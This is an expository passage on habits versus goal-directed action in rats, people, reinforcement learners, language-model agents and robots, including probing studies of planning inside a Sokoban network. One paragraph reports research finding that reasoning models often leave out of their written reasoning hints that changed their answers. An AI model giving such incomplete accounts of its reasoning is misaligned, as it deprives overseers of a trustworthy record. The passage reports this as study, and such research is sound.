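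Planning problems are not arbitrary functions, since a short list of what each action does can describe an enormous number of situations. Ginsberg's argument left open whether such problems always have short universal plans as well, but later work supports him. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, define three standards of completeness for universal plans and prove that a plan that is both small and fast can't meet even the weakest of them in general, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. An earlier paper, *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, points out that the difficulty disappears if either requirement is dropped. A machine with unlimited storage can look up every answer in a giant table, and one with unlimited time can work out each answer from scratch, which amounts to planning.

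Neural networks have changed the practical side of the dispute. A network doesn't store a separate answer for each situation, and it can respond sensibly to situations that never came up in training. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet AlphaGo's policy network could choose good moves with only a few million weights. This works as long as similar situations call for similar actions. Ginsberg objected that in chess, moving one piece by a single square can change the best move. A network is likely to make mistakes in such cases.

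In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, with and without look-ahead search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the same as the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion. With search, the same network reached 5,185, which means it would win practically every game against the network alone. Ginsberg had suggested that the ability to do better by thinking longer separates cognitive from noncognitive behaviour. The network alone does the same amount of computing for every move, but with search it can spend extra time on a difficult position.

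## How experiments tell a habit from a goal-directed act

DeepMind could switch off AlphaGo Zero's look-ahead to measure what it contributed. Psychologists can't do that to a rat, so they have to infer from its behaviour why it presses a lever. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or out of habit, because pressing has brought food before and the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, whether or not the rat still wants the food. Both kinds of pressing look the same until something changes, such as how much the rat wants the food.

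Here "reactive" means having no world model and not looking ahead. Memory isn't in dispute, since a habit also depends on the past.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, at the University of California, ran three groups of hungry rats through a 14-junction maze once a day and counted each entry into a dead end as an error. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on the data, these rats improved only a little over the 17 days. The third group found no food until day 11, then found it every day.

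On day 12 this group's errors dropped sharply. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a similar figure, shows that from then on these rats did as well as the group that had found food in the maze every day, although they had found food there only once before. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout all along but had lacked a reason to use it. He called this latent learning, and called what the rats had acquired a cognitive map.

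The temporal-difference learner in the corridor couldn't have done this. It passes value back one square per run, so after a single reward only its estimate for the last square would have changed. Methods that credit the whole run at once would have strengthened the wrong turns the rats were still making on day 11, along with the right ones.

Strict behaviourists replied that the unfed rats had received rewards. An experimenter lifted each rat out when it reached the end, which may have been a relief, and the slight improvement of the rats that never found food fits this explanation. On this account, ten days of weak reward built the right habits, and the food made the rats perform them more vigorously. Clark Hull, the school's leading theorist, later held that the size of a reward affects how strongly an animal performs a habit, not how quickly the habit forms.

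In an experiment published in 1949, John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze that had a distinctive box at each end and no food. He then placed each rat directly in one of the boxes, this time with food, so it made no turn to get there. When he returned the rats to the start, most of them turned towards that box. Relief at leaving the maze should have strengthened both turns equally, so it does not easily explain this preference. Hull's followers could suppose that the sight of a turn triggered a faint anticipation of the box beyond it, but anticipating where an action leads is close to what Tolman proposed.

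### Making the food worthless

Latent learning shows that rats know more than which responses have been rewarded, but it does not show whether a particular action depends on that knowledge. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, published a test for this, called outcome devaluation.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for now pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill and had come to refuse a food, so the difference had to come from what the rats knew about the lever.

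*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that an animal passes this test only if it knows that the action produces the outcome and decides whether to act based on what the outcome is worth to it now. These two conditions are close to those for being a goal-directed agent.

Adams reported in 1982 that with more training, rats' lever pressing came to depend less on whether they wanted the food. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was made unpleasant. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food, even though they wouldn't have eaten the pellets.

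Experimenters have to run the test without food because the rat could otherwise learn during it. If a press produced a pellet the rat now dislikes, that experience would weaken the habit of pressing, and the rat would slow down without having anticipated the pellet. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment where this happened. Rats learned to press levers for sugar pellets, and some then learned to associate the pellets with nausea. In a test without food, those rats pressed as much as the others. They pressed less once the experimenters delivered pellets again, so a test with food would have made their habit look like a goal-directed act.

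Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began with a lever sliding into the cage. Rats took account of the food's value after one session but rapidly stopped doing so with further training. Other rats, on schedules where faster pressing brings more food, have stayed goal-directed through extended training. A distinct signal seems to encourage habits, and a close link between effort and reward seems to discourage them.

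### The same test on learning algorithms

To see what the test detects, suppose a program can press a lever, which has always produced a pellet worth 1.0, or groom itself, which is worth 0.2. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless in a place with no lever.

A model-free learner stores only the values of the two actions, and it can correct the value of pressing only by pressing. When it meets the lever again after the pellets are devalued, that value is still 1.0, so it presses. If each unrewarded press lowers the value by 10%, it drops to 0.9, then 0.81, and falls below 0.2 after 16 presses. An identical learner whose pellets are still good does exactly the same in a test without food, so devaluation has no effect on how the learner behaves in that test.

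If pellets arrive during the test, the learner with good pellets keeps its value of 1.0 and continues to press, while the other still stops after 16 presses. The two learners now differ, as the groups of rats did when they received sugar pellets again, even though neither learner has any record of what the lever produces.

A model-based learner stores what pressing produces (a pellet) separately from what a pellet is worth. Once the pellets are worthless, it calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0, so it grooms instead of pressing from the start.

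Computational work typically assumes that habits come from model-free learning and goal-directed acts from model-based planning, according to Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*. However, some researchers think that repeating an action strengthens the habit whether or not a reward follows. On their account, a habit stores no value, so it isn't a cached estimate of reward.

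There are also learners between these two. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how often each action can be expected to lead to each future state, usually counting later visits for less. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σ M(a, s) R(s)

where M(a, s) is the expected number of visits to state s after action a, and R(s) is the reward there. The learner gets M from experience of whole journeys, and doesn't work it out step by step.

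Suppose a left door leads through a red room to cheese worth 10, and a right door leads through a blue room to seeds worth 4. If the cheese becomes worthless, the learner only has to change one value in R. The left door is now worth 0 and the right door 4, so the learner switches to the right door at once and passes the devaluation test. Vamplew and colleagues' agent, which recorded food and danger separately, could adjust quickly for a similar reason.

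Now suppose the cheese is good again, but the experimenter has rearranged the passages. The learner starts in each room in turn and finds that the red room now leads to the seeds and the blue room to the cheese. A planner combines this with what it knows about the doors and goes right. The successor learner still has "cheese" stored under the left door, because it hasn't used that door since the change. It goes left and gets the seeds.

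| Learner | What it stores | Food becomes worthless | Passages change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | The value of each action | Must relearn | Must relearn |
| Successor representation | Where each action eventually leads, and what each place is worth | Adjusts at once | Must relearn |
| Model-based | What each step leads to, and what each place is worth | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

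Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with people in 2017. Participants adjusted somewhat to changes in both rewards and routes, but better to changes in rewards. A pure model-free learner would have failed to adjust to either, and a perfect planner would have adjusted equally well to both, so people may use a mixture of methods.

An animal can also use a model before the test begins. Sutton's Dyna design, from around 1990, simulates actions with a learned model and uses the results to update its stored action values. If it does this between the devaluation and the test, it can avoid the lever during the test by looking up a stored value, without planning. Passing the test therefore shows that knowledge of the outcome affected the action, but not when the agent used that knowledge.

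### The two-step task

Devaluation works best once per animal, because the animal learns from the test. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that tests for planning on every trial. Each of the 17 participants chose between two options about 200 times. Each option led to its own pair of further options 70 per cent of the time, and to the other option's pair the rest of the time. The options in these pairs paid money with probabilities that changed slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

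In story versions of the task, the player first chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and rocket B does the reverse. Suppose a player takes rocket A, lands on the blue planet, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to take rocket A again, because that choice led to a win. A planner becomes more likely to take rocket B, because it is more likely to reach the blue planet. If the win raises the planner's estimated chance of winning on blue from 0.5 to 0.6, and its estimate for red stays at 0.5, then its estimated chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 with rocket A and 0.57 with rocket B.

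Daw and colleagues found that a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, especially when that choice had led where it usually did. They concluded that people combine model-free and model-based learning.

But a model-free learner can imitate a planner here, as Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015. It only has to treat the previous trial's planet and result as part of its present situation. It can then learn four responses by trial and error:

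- after a win on red or a loss on blue, take rocket A
- after a win on blue or a loss on red, take rocket B

This list produces the switch after an unusual win without predicting where either rocket will go. Like the robot that recorded which end it came from, it shows that a table of responses with a small memory can produce behavior that seems to require more than a table. The problem is most serious for animals, which often train on such tasks for thousands of trials and so have time to learn the list. People usually get an explanation of the task and do only a few hundred trials.

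The task can also make planning look like habit. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given fuller instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. They argued that some apparently model-free choices come from people planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. Neither pattern of choices, therefore, reliably shows whether a person was planning.

### Why habits are hard to produce in people

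Psychologists have had trouble producing habits in a laboratory, even though everyone seems to have them. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the evidence, they found only one experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. In that experiment, which Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009, participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one until they were full. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing the key for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

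De Wit's team tried five times to get a similar effect and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an electric shock to the wrist. Some had two trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants it was safe. Those with more training were no more likely to keep pressing when a signal warned of a shock to that wrist. This experiment alone may be weak evidence, because 33 trials is very little practice compared with years of locking a front door, but two of the other attempts repeated Tricomi's own task and also failed. Later, four laboratories jointly ran a preregistered experiment and also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

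One explanation is that people can override a habit if they have time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise responses to symbols for several days and then changed some of the correct responses. Participants mostly responded correctly when they could take their time, but often gave the old response when they had to answer within roughly half a second. On this view, the usual devaluation tests miss habits because people have enough time to correct themselves.

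A response that looks like a habit may not be one. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that people who had seemed to respond out of habit showed on other tests that they knew about outcomes that could have controlled what they did. Someone who keeps responding may also have misunderstood the task, or may never have learned which action produced which outcome.

Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for worthless outcomes, either because their habits are unusually strong or because their goal-directed control is unusually weak. A devaluation test by itself can't decide between the two, because both lead to the same behaviour. De Wit and colleagues favour weak control, since repetition, which is supposed to strengthen habits, doesn't seem to affect the results of these tests.

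### Practised actions in language-model agents

A high performance score doesn't show that an AI agent is goal-directed, because a habit can also earn one as long as nothing changes. Counting lever presses has the same limitation. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes behavioural tests that examine an agent's actions, context and strategy as well as its performance. Researchers can also copy an agent exactly, give one copy more training and compare it with the other.

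Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test to Adams's in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They trained seven language models to imitate recorded runs in three text environments: a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. At various points in the training, they presented situations from recorded runs but changed the task so that the recorded next action was wrong. For example, the product page would be the same, but the user now wanted the product in red instead of blue. They then measured how often the model still chose blue.

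This changes the goal in words, whereas Adams changed the value of food by making rats ill, but both test whether a practised action depends on the goal. Each test of the model covers only its next action, so the model gets no feedback it could use to correct itself.

With more training, the models generally repeated the old action more often. In the household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 2.6 per cent before training to 11.1 per cent after 20 updates and 42.9 per cent after 800. Ministral-8B's rose from 6 to 55 per cent. Some of the early rise could come from a change in answer format, because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as not repeating the action. But the rate also rose between 20 and 800 updates in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment.

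Because imitation differs from reinforcement, Liu and colleagues also trained one small model by reward. The rate at which it took the old action rose from 1.4 to 12.6 per cent in the household, from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent in the laboratory and from 10 to 34.8 per cent in the shop. This is a single model, and even at the end it usually did something other than the old action. Those other actions weren't necessarily good choices, though a wrong next action can sometimes be corrected later.

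The models also acted when they had no usable goal. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and let the models ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81 per cent of its household responses and 95 per cent of its shop responses. In household situations that suggested an obvious next step, such as holding an object next to a shelf, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent where a choice remained open. This resembles a cue triggering a habit, though a model might also act because it has inferred a likely goal from its earlier steps.

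Stating the goal didn't guarantee that a model would use it. Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples that repeated the task before each action. In one test it correctly wrote that two phones had to go in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Like the blue-minimising robot with the intelligent side module, it had information that didn't control its actions.

Changes to training can reduce the problem, so practice alone doesn't determine how habitual an agent becomes. Liu and colleagues penalised a model when its recorded response became too easy to predict under a different task. The model then repeated old actions less, and its average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

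Reward can also teach an agent when to abandon a rule, if the agent sometimes tries the alternative. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines small language models trained on nine million puzzle games, in which what a model has learned can conflict with what it sees. For example, a model that has learned that a certain key opens a chest should switch to an alternative when the evidence against that key is strong enough.

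An agent could fail any of these tests because it lacks the ability to pass, rather than because it is acting out of habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore first checks what the agent can do, then changes its grid world in ways that keep the task equally difficult.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a full devaluation experiment in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but have not yet run it. One copy of a language-model agent would learn briefly which responses earn rewards, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

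If only the copy with long training kept responding, and it still knew which response earned which outcome, that would suggest a strong habit. If both copies kept responding and knew little about the outcomes, that would suggest weak goal-directed control. But the text a language model learned from includes descriptions of habits, so the model might produce the expected pattern by imitating them. Schulz and Scheuber would check this with a copy that reads a record of the training without undergoing it. They would also disable the pathway that links cues directly to responses, if they can find it. An agent with an overly strong habit should then take the outcome's value into account again, while one with weak goal-directed control should not.

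## Whether systems trained only by reward stay reactive

Here "reactive" means acting without predicting what the action leads to. When the designer supplies neither a world model nor a search procedure, model-free reinforcement might build a large set of responses that happened to earn reward, or it might build a system that looks ahead. Memory matters mainly because it gives a network somewhere to work out what its actions lead to. Behavioural tests judge an agent by what it does, but with an artificial network, researchers can also look inside for a plan.

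### A network that plays Sokoban

The most closely studied case is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so getting one stuck in a corner usually loses the level. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target often blocks the way for another box.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on such puzzles by model-free reinforcement learning. They asked whether an agent could count as planning without an explicit model of its environment or explicit simulation. Two of the signs they looked for were handling new levels after training on a small set and making good use of extra thinking time. The agent did both, and it outperformed networks with more specialised designs for planning. But an agent with a good enough collection of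 rules of thumb might show the same signs.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates every layer three times, and a square's new numbers depend mostly on those of the squares around it. A Sokoban player can see the whole state of the game, so in principle a rule without memory could play perfectly, but the network can use its memory to store unfinished work.

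In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of this kind for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and its plans influence its actions. They looked for each of these three features inside the network.

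### Reading and changing its plans

Bush and colleagues began with probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes' only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

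The F1 score measures a probe's accuracy and reaches 1 only if the probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. For pushes, the probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised its scores to only about 0.4. The network was therefore storing information about future pushes that such probes couldn't get from the nearby squares.

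Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list ("left now, up next, then right"). They used probes to predict the action at each future step. The probes did only slightly better when given a whole layer of the network's memory than when given the picture of the board, so the plan is more like arrows on the board than a list of moves.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next tried changing the plan. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never steps here" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long route to its memory of the first square of that route. The network filled in the rest of the long route itself. When they did this in the third layer,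 the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. In a similar test with a box that could be pushed along either of two routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' readings came steadily closer to what the agent eventually did. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few updates later, the plan took a longer route that left the corridor open.

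In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six extra thinking steps raised a similar network's success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without those steps, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only with the extra time. A probe could predict more than 90 per cent of the pushes 50 steps before they happened.

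Training by reward had also taught this agent to give up a little reward for more time to compute. Early in a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent in most levels then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps.

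### How the routes grow

Bush and colleagues noticed that the arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, along several routes at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. If a box is eight pushes from its target and a route grows by one square per update, growing it from one end takes eight updates, while growing it from both ends takes four.

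*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. Some of the 32 numbers for each square stand for a push in one direction. If the number for "push right" is high on one square, the network's weights raise the same number on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights let a route turn a corner. Because the weights represent where each push leads, they contain part of a world model.

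Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route replace it. Where two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers disabled the weights that let a "down" route and a "right" route suppress each other, both stayed active.

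To test how much the agent depended on the 59 route-carrying channels, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped them from keeping information between moves. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route-carrying channels.

Whether this counts as planning depends on how strictly one applies the requirement to compare results. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal score for whole plans, and tentatively concluded that the agent does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. The 2025 work did find competition between routes, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though each extra step reduces the reward. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target first. The network is more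 than a set of reflexes, because it predicts where pushes lead and rejects routes that fail, but it is less than a textbook planner, because it doesn't add up the reward for each alternative.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by reasoning internally. But its goal is fixed. Bush and colleagues found that the agent replans when walls appear or disappear, but its only input is the board, so nobody can give it a new goal, such as leaving one box where it is.

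The method also works on boards larger than the 10 by 10 ones used in training. With a modified output stage, the network solved winding test levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but it failed on larger ones however long it ran. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-growing weights by 1.4, longer routes stayed stable and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level.

### Other networks and other games

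Because a network whose memory has the shape of the board is unusually well suited to Sokoban, Bush and colleagues also trained a more ordinary image-processing network, which has 24 blocks of layers and keeps nothing from one move to the next. Readings of future pushes taken from its blocks improved up to about the tenth block, and readings of the agent's own steps improved up to about the sixteenth. Changing the plan in the first block changed what the agent did. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a system with no memory, which is reactive in the strict sense, can still look ahead between seeing the board and making its move.

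Results from a second game were less clear. In a small version of Pac-Man, where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, Bush and colleagues used probes and found little sign of a plan for the whole game, but they could detect which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They think the agent plans as far as the next pill or edible ghost, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

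In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network of the program Leela Chess Zero without its search. In selected positions, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. So a network may look ahead to some extent internally even when it plays without a search program. But Leela's network learns partly by imitating the results of a search, so this look-ahead didn't come from reward alone.

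### Maps in blind agents

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which sees the whole board, the agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) couldn't see and sensed only their own movement. Erik Wijmans and colleagues used reward to train them to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents reached about 95 per cent of their destinations in houses they had never been in.

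The agents often followed walls, which looked like a reflex, but they also used about the last thousand steps of experience. To find out what they remembered, the researchers let one agent finish a trip and passed its memory to a second agent at the same starting point. The second agent took a shorter path, skipping detours that the first had made. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the house from the memory, although nothing in the training required one.

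The maps tended to leave out dead ends that the agent had explored but keep the useful route, as one would expect if reward preserves only the knowledge that helps to earn it. The agents did accept a new destination each time, which is a small part of the generality that the world-model theorem assumes.

Later work has moved from simulation to a physical robot. In *Reasoning in Visual Navigation of End-to-End Trained Agents* (2025), Steeven Janny and colleagues analysed 262 trips by a fast-moving robot in a real building. The robot's network had learned how the robot moves and could use this to forecast its position between observations. The network's memory also held fairly precise plans, but only for a limited distance ahead.

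### Reward for correct answers

Reward has also changed how language models work, but unlike a blank network, a language model has already learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of text. Zhu points out that this task can teach several kinds of prediction. Text about a person who drops a glass may require the model to predict what the person does, what happens to the glass, or which action explains the pieces on the floor. A model can therefore learn something about the effects of actions before it receives any reward.

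The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reward can make a pretrained model better at solving problems. To create an experimental model called R1-Zero, the company rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers in a required format, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. Nobody graded the intermediate steps or gave the model worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of words to thousands as it began to check its work and try other methods.

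Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the model already produced passages of self-checking before reward training. They also traced part of the growth in answer length to the training formula, which spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words. Each word of a long wrong answer therefore received a smaller penalty than each word of a short one, so longer answers aren't in themselves evidence of deeper thought.

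In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reward had taught models anything new. The models trained by reward did better than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that reward had mainly made good solutions more likely, and had narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. *ProRL*, a 2025 study from Nvidia, used longer training on more varied tasks and reported success on some problems that the original model failed to solve regardless of the number of attempts. How much reward adds seems to depend on how long the training lasts and what it covers.

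The written steps also give the model a memory, as the note did for the corridor robot. The model produces each word by applying the same fixed rule to the text in front of it. Suppose the text lists a hundred events, some of which are presses of a lamp's switch, and asks whether the lamp ends up on. To answer immediately, the model has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. If it writes "on" or "off" after each event, it only has to combine the last word it wrote with the next event.

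Writing out intermediate steps makes a large difference to what such models can compute. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that, with enough written steps, the kind of network behind most language models can solve any problem a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Without those steps, it almost certainly can't solve all of these problems.

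An agent built from a language model can keep its notes for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and tracks the agent's state. The harness can run the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. The agent can then write down a plan, find that a step has failed and change the plan, all without changing the network's weights.

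However, a written plan does not necessarily control what the model does, as the model that wrote "safe" and used the drawer showed. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what produced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39 per cent of these cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25 per cent.

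### Shortcuts in place of models

A network can also perform well without learning the model one would expect. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train an existing network a little further on a new task and see how it generalizes to new cases. If the network has learned how a planet moves under gravity, its predictions on related tasks should reflect gravity too. They call the test an inductive-bias probe because it shows which answers a network tends to favor when the data allow more than one.

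Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and that changed depending on which solar systems they used. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the simple law that governs them.

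Another network predicted legal moves in the board game Othello. It tended to treat two different positions as the same if they allowed the same next moves. The differences it ignored don't affect which moves are legal next, but they matter a great deal to a player planning five moves ahead. The myopic agents in the world-model theorems had a similar weakness, since they could do well at the next step with little other information.

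In an earlier study by the same group, a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan gave valid directions nearly all the time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets and flyovers. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

These networks learned by prediction, without reward, so they don't show what reinforcement would have produced, but they do show that good performance is weak evidence of a complete model, however a network is trained. The Sokoban network's model is also incomplete, though less so. It represents where pushes lead, which matters in almost every level, but not the extra steps in a longer route, because the shorter route usually wins the race between routes.

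### Unfamiliar games

An agent can learn shortcuts on tasks it has practised, so a fairer test of generality uses tasks it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games on a coloured grid, all of which people can solve. The agent sees the grid and knows which actions are available, but nobody tells it the rules, what the actions do or what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out a goal and then reach it.

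The scoring also penalises blind trial and error. At launch, the score for a level depended on the square of the ratio of a person's action count to the agent's. An agent that finished a level in 100 actions when a person needed 10 would therefore score 1 per cent on it.

In March 2026, the best score for a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 per cent, and it was reasonable to say that language-model agents were helpless without instructions. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the Standard harness, which is the same for all models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

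The same model produced both September figures, so different training can't explain the gap between them. The gap shows how much an agent's success in a new environment can depend on what it keeps from earlier steps and how it keeps it. The rise since March is harder to explain, because models like Astra combine pretraining on text, imitation and reward, and a score can't separate their contributions. The rise does count against the idea that such a combination can produce only practised responses. But these are small games with clear feedback, so success in them doesn't guarantee success somewhere like a kitchen.

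### Robots that act directly and robots that predict

Most recent general-purpose robot policies learn first by imitation. Human operators control a robot through thousands of tasks, and a network learns to reproduce the robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. Many of these networks start from a pretrained vision-language model. In the simplest designs, the network outputs movements without first producing a prediction or a written plan.

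Such policies can be both skilful and brittle. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested a range of them on a standard set of simulated tasks with small changes. Moving the camera or the robot's starting position could lower success from 95 per cent to below 30. Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference, and further tests suggested this was because the policies often ignored the instruction altogether. They had learned what people usually did in each scene, which is close to what psychologists call a habit.

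Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its designers trained a network to predict missing and future parts of more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's actions change the scene. The robot receives a picture of the goal and uses model predictive control with the learned model to find the movements that should bring it closest to that picture.

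V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the training data, compared with 15 per cent for Octo, a policy that maps images directly to movement. With a box, the figures were 65 and 10 per cent. But Octo was older and smaller, and the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of intermediate goals, which reduced the planning it had to do. V-JEPA 2 also needed about 16 seconds to choose each movement, which is far too slow to catch a slipping object.

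Newer designs try to combine prediction with speed. CoT-VLA (2025) first generates an image of what the scene should look like a little later, then produces the movements to get there. Its designers report that it outperformed a leading direct policy by 17 per cent on real tasks. Zhu describes a broader family of world-action models, which learn to predict future observations and actions together. One of them, Nvidia's DreamZero (2026), starts from a video generator and runs about seven times a second. Nvidia reports that it did more than twice as well as leading direct policies on new tasks and in new surroundings. The developers made these comparisons themselves, and the systems differ in size and training data as well as in whether they predict.

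Developers usually add reward late in training. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a policy that first learned from demonstrations and then improved through its own attempts and human corrections. It learned to estimate how close it was to finishing a task, and to favour actions that brought it closer. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this second stage more than doubled how many it completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. Reward could improve the robot's coffee-making because imitation had already taught it a method that sometimes worked.

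## Whether evolution led from reflexes to general intelligence, and whether it can be repeated

Every human being descends from organisms that only sensed and reacted. This is the best evidence that reactive systems can grow into generally intelligent ones. The process took nearly four billion years and had no designer. Natural selection has no foresight and simply keeps the variants that leave the most descendants, yet starting from single cells it eventually produced animals that plan days ahead.

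*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that evolution shows intelligent machines are possible. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so engineers probably can too. This may mean that a problem blind evolution solved can't be extremely hard, and it may also mean that engineers could run something like evolution again inside a computer.

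Here "reactive" means having no world model and no look-ahead. Our ancestry shows that reactive organisms can have intelligent descendants, but those descendants may have stopped being reactive as they became intelligent. Living species give some idea of what evolution added, though none of them is our ancestor, since today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as our own lineage has.

### How a bacterium finds food

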